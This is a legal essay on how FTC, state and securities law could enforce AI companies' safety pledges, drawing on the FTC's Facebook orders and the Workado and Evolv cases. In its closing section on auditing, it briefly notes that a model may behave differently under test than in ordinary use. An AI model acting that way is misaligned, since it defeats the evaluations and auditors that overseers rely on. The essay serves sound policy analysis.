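# Consumer protection and securities law as enforcers of AI companies' public promises

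## Promises by AI companies and the laws against false statements

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of danger. They also sign voluntary commitments with governments and describe their products as safe. Many of these statements are safety pledges, in which a developer says how it will limit the dangers of its models although no contract or statute requires it to. US law still punishes businesses for false or misleading statements to customers or investors, and it makes no exception for AI. Other countries have comparable rules, but this discussion covers only US law.

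One such pledge falls due at the end of 2026. On 29 September, senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump. The companies agreed, among other things, to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether their internal controls were working, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord gave no dates, but the six companies supplied them in early December. Each is to hire its auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

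If one of the six has hired nobody by 1 January 2027, the White House probably could not do anything about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord "a statement of principles" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

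Yet the FTC is the most likely enforcer. The day after the signing, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). When seven AI companies made an earlier set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a post from the law firm Kelley Drye, already argued that the FTC could act on them. On this view, the FTC has a case if a company breaks a promise that reached consumers, whether it made the promise in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech.

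The post's main precedent is a line of FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Those cases show that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, but the companies' claims of compliance were false when they made them. A promise of future action, such as "we will hire an auditor", is harder to prove false. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

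### Four kinds of statement

How far the law applies depends heavily on the kind of statement a company made. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page where the company describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, contains examples of all four main kinds.

A claim of present fact describes what the company does or has done, such as "Before releasing new models, we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks." An investigator can check that claim against the company's records for each release. A promise of future conduct may not be possible to check yet. For example, Anthropic writes that when models reach certain capability thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards around security and deployment," but an investigator can't check whether it kept that promise until a model reaches a threshold.

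A statement of belief reports what the company thinks. Anthropic describes its voluntary safety policy as reflecting "what we believe best practices should be", which would be false if the people who run Anthropic believed something else. Outsiders can rarely show this, though internal emails sometimes do. With statements of values, such as the page's reference to a "fundamental commitment to safety", it is difficult even to name a fact that would make them false.

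A single statement can combine fact, opinion and promise. Whether Anthropic tested a model before release is a matter of fact, but whether the testing was "thorough" is partly a matter of judgement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the September meeting that the industry would advance the technology and "do it responsibly and safely". This is worded as a promise, but a court would probably treat it as puffery, a statement so vague or promotional that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on it. The auditor pledge is a much stronger basis for a legal claim because it specifies an act and a date.

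### Deception

The FTC's authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Only the FTC, not customers, can sue under Section 5. The working definition of deception is a three-element test from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but a federal appeals court later cited it with approval, according to a legal outline from the ANA, the American advertisers' trade association.

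To prove deception, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It does not have to find a customer who was actually misled or show that the company intended to mislead anyone, so an honest mistake can count as deception.

The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the statement. A seller is not liable for every foolish reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark (the letter's example). But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company addresses a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement. The FTC might treat a safety framework similarly, since mostly specialists and corporate buyers read it.

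The FTC also considers the whole communication rather than isolated phrases, which matters for the testing claim quoted above. On Anthropic's page, that claim is in a list that begins "we may employ the following techniques". Read strictly, the company has said only that it may test. An ordinary reader probably thinks that Anthropic tests every new model, and the FTC's position is that a qualification does not necessarily correct a misleading overall impression. But this qualification is at the head of the list, not in fine print, and a reader with some expertise would notice it.

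The last element is materiality, which means the statement must be likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. A company may offer evidence to rebut the presumption. If the rebuttal fails, the FTC needs no separate proof of injury, because it regards injury and materiality as the same concept.

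There is reason to doubt that either presumption covers a safety pledge, although both appear to. The presumption about express claims rests on a remark by the Supreme Court that a business willing to promote its products presumably believes consumers are interested in the advertising. A company that signs an accord at the White House may be addressing the president, Congress or its own staff much more than its customers. When the FTC wrote about safety in 1983, it cited a case about the tyre maker Firestone, in which the danger was to the people buying the tyres. Many AI safety pledges concern dangers to everybody, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. Subscribers may care about that too, but an enforcer might have to prove that this concern affects which chatbot they choose.

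The FTC generally leaves statements of opinion alone if consumers understand whose opinion it is and what its limits are. But it can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it, or if the listener reasonably hears a statement of fact. According to a note in the letter, the FTC will also generally treat expert opinions as representations of fact. AI developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, so if one of them writes "we believe this model is safe to release", the FTC could reasonably argue that the sentence is a factual claim.

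### Reasonable basis and unfairness

A company can violate Section 5 with a claim that nobody has shown to be false. Under the FTC's early-1980s policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company that makes an objective claim about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. It must have that basis before it publishes the claim. A company that runs the tests only afterwards has violated the law even if the results support the claim, although the FTC says it will often decline to bring a case when later evidence proves the claim true.

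If a company claims a specific level of support ("tests prove"), it must have at least that level. Otherwise the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing several factors, including the type of claim, the consequences if it is false, the cost of gathering evidence and the amount of support that experts in the field consider reasonable. For a claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, the consequences of error weigh in favor of a demanding standard. Expert opinion is less helpful, because methods for testing dangerous capabilities are new and specialists disagree about what a good result proves.

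This rule may be the FTC's most practical tool against AI developers, because the agency can begin by asking a company for the evidence behind its claim. If necessary, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena and can require documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. According to the policy statement, such inquiries will rarely become public before they end. The rule covers only objective claims, so it is of little use against a statement of values.

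A company's practice can be unfair even if the company made no statement about it. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC set out a three-part test for unfairness, which Congress later wrote into the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Most cases involve lost money, but unwarranted health and safety risks can also count as substantial injury. In the letter, the FTC excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms" but accepts "a significant risk of concrete harm" in a note to the same passage.

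An AI agent that breaks into a customer's accounts would be an easy case under the injury test. Catastrophes that have not happened fall between the two phrases just quoted. The FTC would also have to weigh the product's benefits and the burdens of any remedy, including lost innovation. The agency has shown restraint on technical hazards before. According to the 1980 letter, it turned down a petition for a rule on disclosing aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying fluorocarbons.

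### When a promise about the future is false

Someone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it, and a specific promise usually also implies that they have some grounds for expecting to be able to. These implied claims are true or false when the promise is made, even though nobody yet knows whether it will be kept. So the broad rule is that a promise counts as a false statement if the speaker did not intend to keep it or had no basis for making it. Someone who promised honestly and on decent grounds, and then failed, did not make a false statement. The usual remedy for that kind of broken promise is a suit for breach of contract, but safety pledges are by definition not contracts.

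The FTC has sometimes gone further and treated a broken promise as deceptive without mentioning the seller's intent. Its 1983 letter lists "failure to perform promised services" among deceptive practices, and cites cases against sellers who did not meet a guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery or did not honour money-back and maintenance guarantees. These cases might help an enforcer act on a broken safety pledge, but they involved guarantees made to customers about the goods they were buying. If an AI company pledges to have itself audited, it is not clear that the audit is part of what a chatbot subscriber pays for.

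In the earlier example of the missing auditor, if the company's management had already decided in early December not to hire one, the pledge was false when made. If nobody had looked for a candidate or set aside any money, the FTC could argue that the company had no basis for naming 31 December. If negotiations with an audit firm were under way and slipped to February, the company probably deceived no one in December. It could still have deceived customers in January if it kept telling them that an outside auditor was checking its controls.

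Laws against false statements are hard to apply when a company makes a promise honestly and later drops it openly. Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model above a certain level of danger, and two years later announces that it no longer considers itself bound. If the developer meant the promise when it made it, an enforcer would have trouble finding a false statement, because the promise reflected a real intention and the announcement was accurate.

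Customers and enforcers could still challenge a company that drops a pledge, though none of the arguments is easy to make. Customers who signed long contracts while the pledge stood could argue that it was part of what they paid for, which would bring them closer to the guarantee cases. An enforcer could also argue that a word like "commitment" tells a reasonable person that the company will keep the pledge even when doing so becomes expensive. If internal documents showed that executives always regarded the pledge as provisional, the public version would have been misleading from the start. And if the company decided to drop the pledge in March but left it on its website until June, it misstated its intentions for three months.

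Developers can answer most of this by saying that they reserve the right to change their policies. Anthropic's page describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, as "designed to evolve", and Anthropic revised it in February 2026. Developers also have a decent policy argument. Safety frameworks address poorly understood risks, some early versions will be wrong, and a company that faced liability for every open revision would either keep a bad rule or promise less next time. Deception law probably does not cover a clear and public withdrawal of a promise. The FTC might be able to challenge the company's later conduct as unfair, but it would have to prove the injury, and the broken promise would be little help.

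### Investors and the states

Securities law protects investors. Rule 10b-5, the general federal rule against fraud in buying and selling securities, covers misleading statements to investors wherever the company makes them, though most claims require scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material errors and omissions in the registration statement for a share offering, and an investor suing the company need not prove intent. Under both, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A pledge that no subscriber has read may still matter to shareholders if breaking it could lead to lawsuits or the loss of a large customer. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its first public share offering.

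Every state also has a consumer protection law against deceptive, and often unfair, business practices. The attorney general enforces it, and private parties often can too; Kelley Drye considers the states' authority virtually identical to the FTC's. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they have lost money or property. How much authority the states will keep over AI is in dispute. In 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would displace conflicting state AI laws, with Colorado's AI Act as its example. A group of state attorneys general (2026) urged the agency not to adopt it, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, wrote that the usual forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". The proposal is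 aimed at laws that, in the FTC's view, make developers alter truthful outputs, which a state lawsuit over a false safety claim does not require.

The remedies also differ. For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order but no fine. This is often a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years and exposes it to penalties if it breaks the terms. The order can require an outside firm, called an independent assessor, to check and report on the company's compliance. A developer that broke a voluntary promise to hire an auditor could therefore be ordered to hire one.

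| Route | Who may sue | Whom the statement must have misled | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5, deception | FTC | Reasonable consumers; a likelihood is enough | Order or injunction; penalties for breaking an order |
| Section 5, unfairness | FTC | Nobody; the FTC must show substantial injury, actual or likely | Order or injunction; penalties for breaking an order |
| State consumer protection laws | Attorney general; in many states also private parties | Consumers, under tests that vary by state | Injunction, repayment and civil penalties; damages in many private suits |
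| California's UCL, fraudulent practices | Attorney general and certain local prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | Members of the public; a likelihood is enough, but private plaintiffs must usually show their own reliance | Injunction and repayment; civil penalties in public suits only |
| Rule 10b-5 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors who bought or sold | Investors | Damages for investors; injunctions and penalties for the SEC |
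| Section 11 | Buyers of shares issued under the registration statement | Investors; a buyer usually need not have read the document | Damages |

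## Facebook's privacy promises and the FTC orders of 2012 and 2019

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, used its settings pages, help pages and blog posts to tell users how private their information was. The FTC concluded that many of these statements were false, and in 2012 it put the company under an order meant to last at least 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. Both cases were about privacy, but the FTC could use the same procedure against a company that misdescribes how it tests AI models.

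### What Facebook told its users

The FTC's *Complaint* (2012) has eight counts. The one that mattered most later was about a setting that let users restrict their profile information to "Only Friends". The restriction did not apply to apps that those friends used. If a friend installed a quiz, its developer could often collect the user's birthday, photos, workplace and marital status. Facebook offered a way to block this, but put the control behind a link about "applications you use", which someone who used no applications had no reason to click.

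Other statements were more emphatic and easier to disprove. In April 2010 a Facebook employee wrote on the company's blog that it did not share users' information with advertisers unless users told it to, and added: "Any assertion to the contrary is false. Period." Until late May 2010, the site often sent advertisers the ID numbers of users who clicked on their ads, which advertisers could use to look up those users' names. Facebook also told people that nobody could see their photos once they had deactivated their accounts, but anyone who had a photo's web address could still open it.

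The FTC's charge about Facebook's "Verified App" badge is the one most relevant to AI developers' claims about testing. For several months in 2009, app developers could pay $375 to apply for the badge, and Facebook awarded it to about 254 apps. Facebook wrote that these apps had passed a detailed review and that the programme would help users identify secure apps. According to the FTC, Facebook did no more to check the security of these apps than it did for any other app. An AI developer that advertised a special safety review but ran only its ordinary checks could expect a similar charge.

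In December 2009 Facebook also changed its promises, fairly openly. It made friend lists, profile pictures and some other details public, overriding the choices of people who had hidden them. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information. Everyone had to click through a notice in which Facebook promised "more control" and mentioned that some information would be public. The FTC called the notice deceptive because it did not disclose that the change would override users' earlier choices. It called the change itself unfair because Facebook applied it, without users' informed consent, to information it had already collected.

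The unfairness count shows that a company cannot always escape liability by announcing a change in policy. A clearer notice might have answered the deception charge, but Facebook's users had already handed over information, relying on the old promise. An AI company that weakened its protection of customers' stored conversations would be in a similar position. An AI company that dropped a pledge to stop training dangerous models probably would not be, because its customers gave it nothing that the change puts at risk.

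When the FTC announced the case in 2011, it listed these as promises that Facebook did not keep. Most of them were claims of present fact in which Facebook wrongly described how its site worked. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, so no judge ruled on the charges.

### The order of 2012

The FTC made the settlement final in the summer of 2012. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented, concerned that the order might not cover all the representations made on Facebook (FTC, 2012).

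The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it protected the privacy or security of users' information. The ban covered statements about what users could control, what third parties could see and what Facebook did to check on them. The order also required Facebook to get a user's express consent before sharing information more widely than the user's settings allowed.

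The 2012 order required far more than Facebook had promised. The company had to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, with a written risk assessment, an employee in charge and regular testing of its controls. An independent assessor had to review the programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The assessor needed at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection and the approval of an FTC official. Each report had to certify that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report and keep the later ones, handing them over only if the FTC asked.

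Facebook also had to keep, for three years, every widely distributed statement it made about privacy and the materials it relied on to make it. For five years, it had to keep any document that called its compliance into question. A similar duty to keep records would be valuable in a case about AI safety claims.

### Why the second violation costs more

Facebook paid no fine in 2012. When a member of the public asked for one, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the Section 5 violations alleged in its complaint. The maximum penalty for each violation of an order was $16,000 when Facebook settled and $42,530 in 2019. The FTC's January 2025 inflation adjustment raised it to $53,088.

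The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed against Facebook after the FTC referred the case, treats each misrepresentation as a separate violation. In an earlier letter to a privacy group, the FTC described the limit as $16,000 per violation per day. At the 2019 maximum per violation, $5 billion corresponds to about 118,000 violations. More than 100 million Americans used Facebook every day, so a court that counted a violation for every user who saw a misleading setting could have reached an absurd figure. In practice, the threat of such a figure mostly helps the government in settlement talks.

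The difference between the consequences of a first and a second violation grew in 2021. Until then, the FTC had often used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to make first-time offenders repay customers or give up their profits. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) said the agency commonly pursued both remedies. But in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise them. The FTC can still seek money for consumers under Section 19 of the Act, but if the company has not broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must first obtain a final administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An AI company that made a false safety claim while not already under an order would therefore usually face an order and no payment to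 the FTC.

### The assessor and Cambridge Analytica

While the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) was reviewing Facebook's privacy programme as its independent assessor, an app developer named Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that targeted American voters using psychological profiles. The firm received data on up to 87 million people, according to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed to Stop Abuses*. The FTC had already objected, in its first complaint, to apps collecting data about their users' friends.

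Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. Facebook apparently had no audit process to confirm the deletion, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later argued that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook and that the company had not violated the order. The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018, after news reports made the affair public.

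The assessments did not prevent this partly because of how the FTC wrote the 2012 order. The order required the assessor to describe Facebook's controls and certify that they were effective, but it did not say how much evidence the assessor had to gather independently. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that Facebook, which relied on punishing app developers who broke its rules, never told its assessor that the punishment depended partly on how much money the developer brought in. In 2013, for example, the company considered cutting off data to certain apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data.

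Critics blamed PwC too. Chopra wrote that the incentives of private, for-profit overseers may not be well aligned with their task. In Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Consolidated Shareholder Derivative Complaint*, filed in federal court in California, shareholders alleged that PwC had improperly certified the programme from 2013 to 2017. The allegation may be right, but an assessor who asks whether a company has rules will often find that it does, and Facebook had written policies for app developers. PwC would have had to compare individual cases, or hear it from Facebook, to discover that the company enforced those policies unevenly.

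### The complaint of 2019

The government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order in five ways and of one new deception under Section 5. The simplest allegation was that Facebook had resumed its old conduct. Around the time of the first settlement, it had added a warning to its privacy page that friends could share a user's information with apps. About four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed the warning from the desktop version of the page but kept sharing the data. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that the company knew or should have known this was a violation, because the FTC had already complained about the same practice.

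Another allegation concerned a promise Facebook made on 30 April 2014 at F8, its conference for developers. It announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data about users' friends, and that from then on "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves". Facebook told developers, but not users, that existing apps could keep collecting this data for another year. After that year ended, it privately let more than two dozen companies keep their access, in some cases until June 2018.

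The government did not need a new theory of broken promises to challenge Facebook's announcement of a future change. Facebook had allowed the one-year exception from the start, so the announcement misled users about the plan on the day it was made. The private arrangements came later, and an honest company might have changed its plans after 2014. But Facebook kept telling users that their settings controlled who received their data, which was untrue while the arrangements lasted. An enforcer could make the same argument against an AI developer that pledged to restrict a dangerous capability and then quietly exempted a few large customers.

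Internal documents strengthened the case because the government could use them to show that people inside Facebook understood the problem well before users did. By August 2013 Facebook had decided to end access to friends' data because of the privacy risk. An audit the next month found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee expressed surprise that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

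The other allegations were about facial recognition, phone numbers and weak screening of app developers. Facebook's 2018 data policy implied that facial recognition was off until a user turned it on, but it was on by default for about 60 million users. The alleged new deception was that Facebook had collected phone numbers for account security without properly disclosing that it would also use them for advertising.

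### The settlement

Facebook and the government filed a settlement on the same day as the complaint, 24 July 2019, and Judge Timothy Kelly entered it on 23 April 2020, according to the FTC. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required it to pay $5 billion, which went to the Treasury, not to users. Facebook also accepted a new version of the FTC's order, which runs for 20 years from 2020. If the government sues over another violation, the 20 years start again unless the suit fails. Also on 24 July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the SEC $100 million over misleading risk factors.

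The new order gave the independent assessor much more power:

| | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses; an FTC official approves | Facebook chooses; the board's privacy committee and an FTC official approve |
| Evidence | Assessor follows accepted professional standards | Assessor must also cite specific evidence and may not rely mainly on management's word |
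| Weaknesses | No express duty to list them | Assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses |
| Facebook's duty to the assessor | None stated | Facebook must disclose all material facts and misrepresent none |
| Reports | First report goes to the FTC, later ones on request | Every report goes to the FTC |
| Contact with the board | None required | Quarterly meetings, partly without management |

Most of these changes address a specific failure. For example, if the order had required Facebook to disclose material facts in 2013, hiding its uneven enforcement from PwC would have violated it.

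The settlement also changed Facebook's board. The company had to create an independent privacy committee of directors who are not executives or employees and who know something about privacy and compliance. Only a separate nominating committee of independent directors can recommend who joins or leaves the privacy committee. The company can remove a privacy committee member for privacy work done in good faith only if shareholders with two-thirds of the voting power agree. Zuckerberg controlled more than half the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not do this alone.

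Zuckerberg and Facebook's compliance officers must certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies with the 2019 order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. The FTC says a false certification exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties. But they may base their certifications on their own knowledge, statements from staff and summary reports, so an executive who honestly relied on an incomplete summary would probably avoid those penalties.

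Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before introducing it. If a risk is material, the company must also write down which known safeguards it decided not to use, and why. When it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

### The dissents

The commissioners split three to two, with both Democrats opposed (Common Dreams, 2019). The FTC said the penalty was almost 20 times larger than any earlier one for privacy or data security. According to MIT Technology Review, it was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company's share price rose when the figure leaked. Chopra argued that Facebook's potential liability was probably far greater than the penalty. In a 2012 FTC case, Google paid a penalty of more than five times its unjust gains, but the majority cited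 no estimate of Facebook's gains.

Chopra also objected to the settlement's release of Facebook and its officers and directors from liability for any breach of the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, and from every consumer protection claim the FTC knew about by then. The majority had not cited any deposition of Zuckerberg or another officer. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, doubted that the terms would have "a meaningful disciplining effect" and wanted to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, according to NewsBusters' *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019).

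Chopra's objection to the order's design matters more for AI. In his view, the order made Facebook document its decisions about users' data but left the decisions to Facebook. He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. The order requires the assessor to judge whether the privacy programme is effective but sets no benchmark for doing so.

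The majority answered that a lawsuit would take years and might win less, and Chopra accepted that litigation was uncertain. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019), Wilson said the settlement protected users immediately and put "privacy guardrails at every level of the company". The chairman, Joseph Simons, called the penalty "all the more remarkable given the FTC's limited authority", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019).

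The FTC's limited authority is a fair answer to the seatbelt comparison. Congress had passed no general privacy law, so the FTC had no rule on data collection to enforce, and it is hard to know what limits a judge would have imposed. But limited authority is a weak defense of how the FTC treated Zuckerberg. The 2012 order already bound Facebook's officers, and the FTC could have questioned him under oath before giving up its claims.

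### Attempts to go further

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order. It alleged that Meta had not fully complied, that the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme, and that the company had misled parents about its Messenger Kids app. The FTC wanted to ban Meta from profiting from data about users under 18 and from launching new products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the programme complied. It issued an order to show cause, which requires a company to explain why the FTC should not change an existing order. The commissioners then decide the matter, and the company can appeal to a federal court.

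Meta objected that it had paid $5 billion for a settlement that the FTC now wanted to rewrite. In November 2023 Judge Kelly declined to intervene, ruling that he had no jurisdiction over changes to the FTC's own order. Meta then filed a new lawsuit claiming that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, partly because the commissioners act as both prosecutor and judge. Another judge refused to halt the proceeding in March 2024, but adding terms to an existing consent order may still take years. According to the timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), the commissioners issued a decision about their authority to modify the order in January 2025, 20 months after they proposed the changes.

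Shareholders tried to make Meta's leaders pay personally through a derivative suit in Delaware. In such a suit, shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders claimed that Zuckerberg and others had knowingly let Facebook violate the 2012 order, and they sought more than $8 billion to cover the FTC penalty and other costs. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day for $190 million, about 2% of the claim. The court never decided whether the directors were liable.

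The 2012 order was central to that suit because it made false statements about privacy a legal violation. Directors have wide discretion over whether a company keeps a voluntary promise, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. The release that Chopra criticised did not protect the directors, since it covered only the government's claims.

### An order about model safety

Suppose the FTC proved that an AI developer had lied about testing a model before release. An order based on Facebook's would forbid the developer to misrepresent how it tests its models, what safeguards it uses or whether it complies with any government or industry programme, including the White House accord. The developer would need a written safety programme and would have to review each new model before release, recording the safeguards it decided not to use. It would also have to report serious incidents,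 set up a safety committee of independent directors, and keep the evidence behind its public safety claims. The chief executive would sign certifications, and an independent assessor would report to the FTC.

Facebook's duty to get users' consent has no good equivalent for AI companies' safety promises. Facebook users can decide who sees their photos, but a chatbot subscriber cannot consent on behalf of everyone whom a dangerous model might harm. The FTC could instead require an AI company to give public notice before weakening a published safeguard.

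An assessor could use records to check whether the company finished its tests before release, whether it tested the version it released, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results. An assessor could also compare how the company treated large and small customers who broke its rules, which would have exposed Facebook.

Auditing whether the tests were good enough is much harder. Both Facebook orders require the assessor to use procedures "generally accepted in the profession", but few such procedures exist yet for dangerous capabilities. If testers fail to get a model to help with a weapon, the model may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have tried the right approach. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Facebook's leak left traces that an assessor could examine, such as the 450 million requests from a single app, but an undiscovered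 dangerous capability leaves none.

Assessments every two years could also come too late, because developers release several models a year and might withdraw one before the FTC received the assessment covering it. The FTC could require the assessor's approval before each release, as it proposed for Meta's new products in 2023. Developers would probably resist this term more strongly than any other, because it would give an outsider power over their release dates.

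The FTC also could not simply order a company to make its models safe. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" data security programme without specifying what the company had to do. A company that settles usually gives up the right to make that argument, but a judge would still have trouble punishing it for violating a vague term. The FTC would probably require procedures instead, and Chopra's objection would apply again, because a developer could honestly document a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply with the order. To set a firmer limit, the FTC could require the company to follow the danger thresholds in its own safety framework. It would then have to decide whether the company could change those thresholds during the next 20 years.

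## FTC actions on claims about AI products

The FTC has brought a series of cases against companies that sell AI products, but none of those described here concerned a safety pledge. In nearly all of them, the company had made a specific claim about what its product would do for the buyer, which the FTC could check against test results or the product's record. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader theory, that a company can deceive its customers by how it trains its model.

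### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, offered a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway made the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from tests on academic writing. On a mix of non-academic human and AI texts, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI texts. The students had published those results too. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing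 copy and other everyday writing, but did not test it on either.

The FTC's publicity was a little unfair to Workado, because it presented the share of AI texts the tool caught, 53%, as its accuracy on general content. An official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss", but a detector that misses almost half of AI texts can still do much better than chance if it rarely flags human writing. The tool's accuracy was 74.5%, which still means about 15 times as many errors as Workado advertised.

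The FTC charged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it at the time. Under the substantiation rule, the agency did not need to run its own tests and could point out that Workado's evidence came from a different kind of text. An AI developer could make the same mistake by advertising a released model with test results from an early version.

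The commissioners approved the final order against Workado 3–0 in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its AI detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must keep that evidence and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years. The order applies each time Workado repeats a claim, so the company would have to keep testing its tool against newer models, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*. A similar term for claims about a model's safeguards would be demanding for an AI developer, since people keep finding new ways around those safeguards after release.

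Workado also had to email its customers a letter, drafted by the FTC, explaining that the company had stopped making the claim. Workado did not admit wrongdoing or have to pay any money, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising pointed out.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. More than 800 schools in 40 states have used them, according to Government Technology. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its Express scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, which people could leave in their pockets and bags. Evolv also said the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%.

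In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Express scanner at a New York school, and a stabbing followed. The school then made its scanners more sensitive, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. Scanners had also missed an off-duty police officer's weapon and raised the alarm over a student's lunchbox.

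Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, but conceded that it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. This concession undercut several of the company's claims, because schools could catch more knives only by stopping more students who had none and having someone search their bags.

The FTC also objected to Evolv's insistence that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. The scanners detected only metal, and the FTC called the difference "solely a marketing distinction" in its complaint, as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

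Evolv's November 2024 settlement required it to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. The settlement also bans false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons, how they compare with metal detectors and how they use AI. A business locked into a long contract with an AI developer that had lied about its safety tests might benefit more from a right to cancel than from a promise of more accurate advertising.

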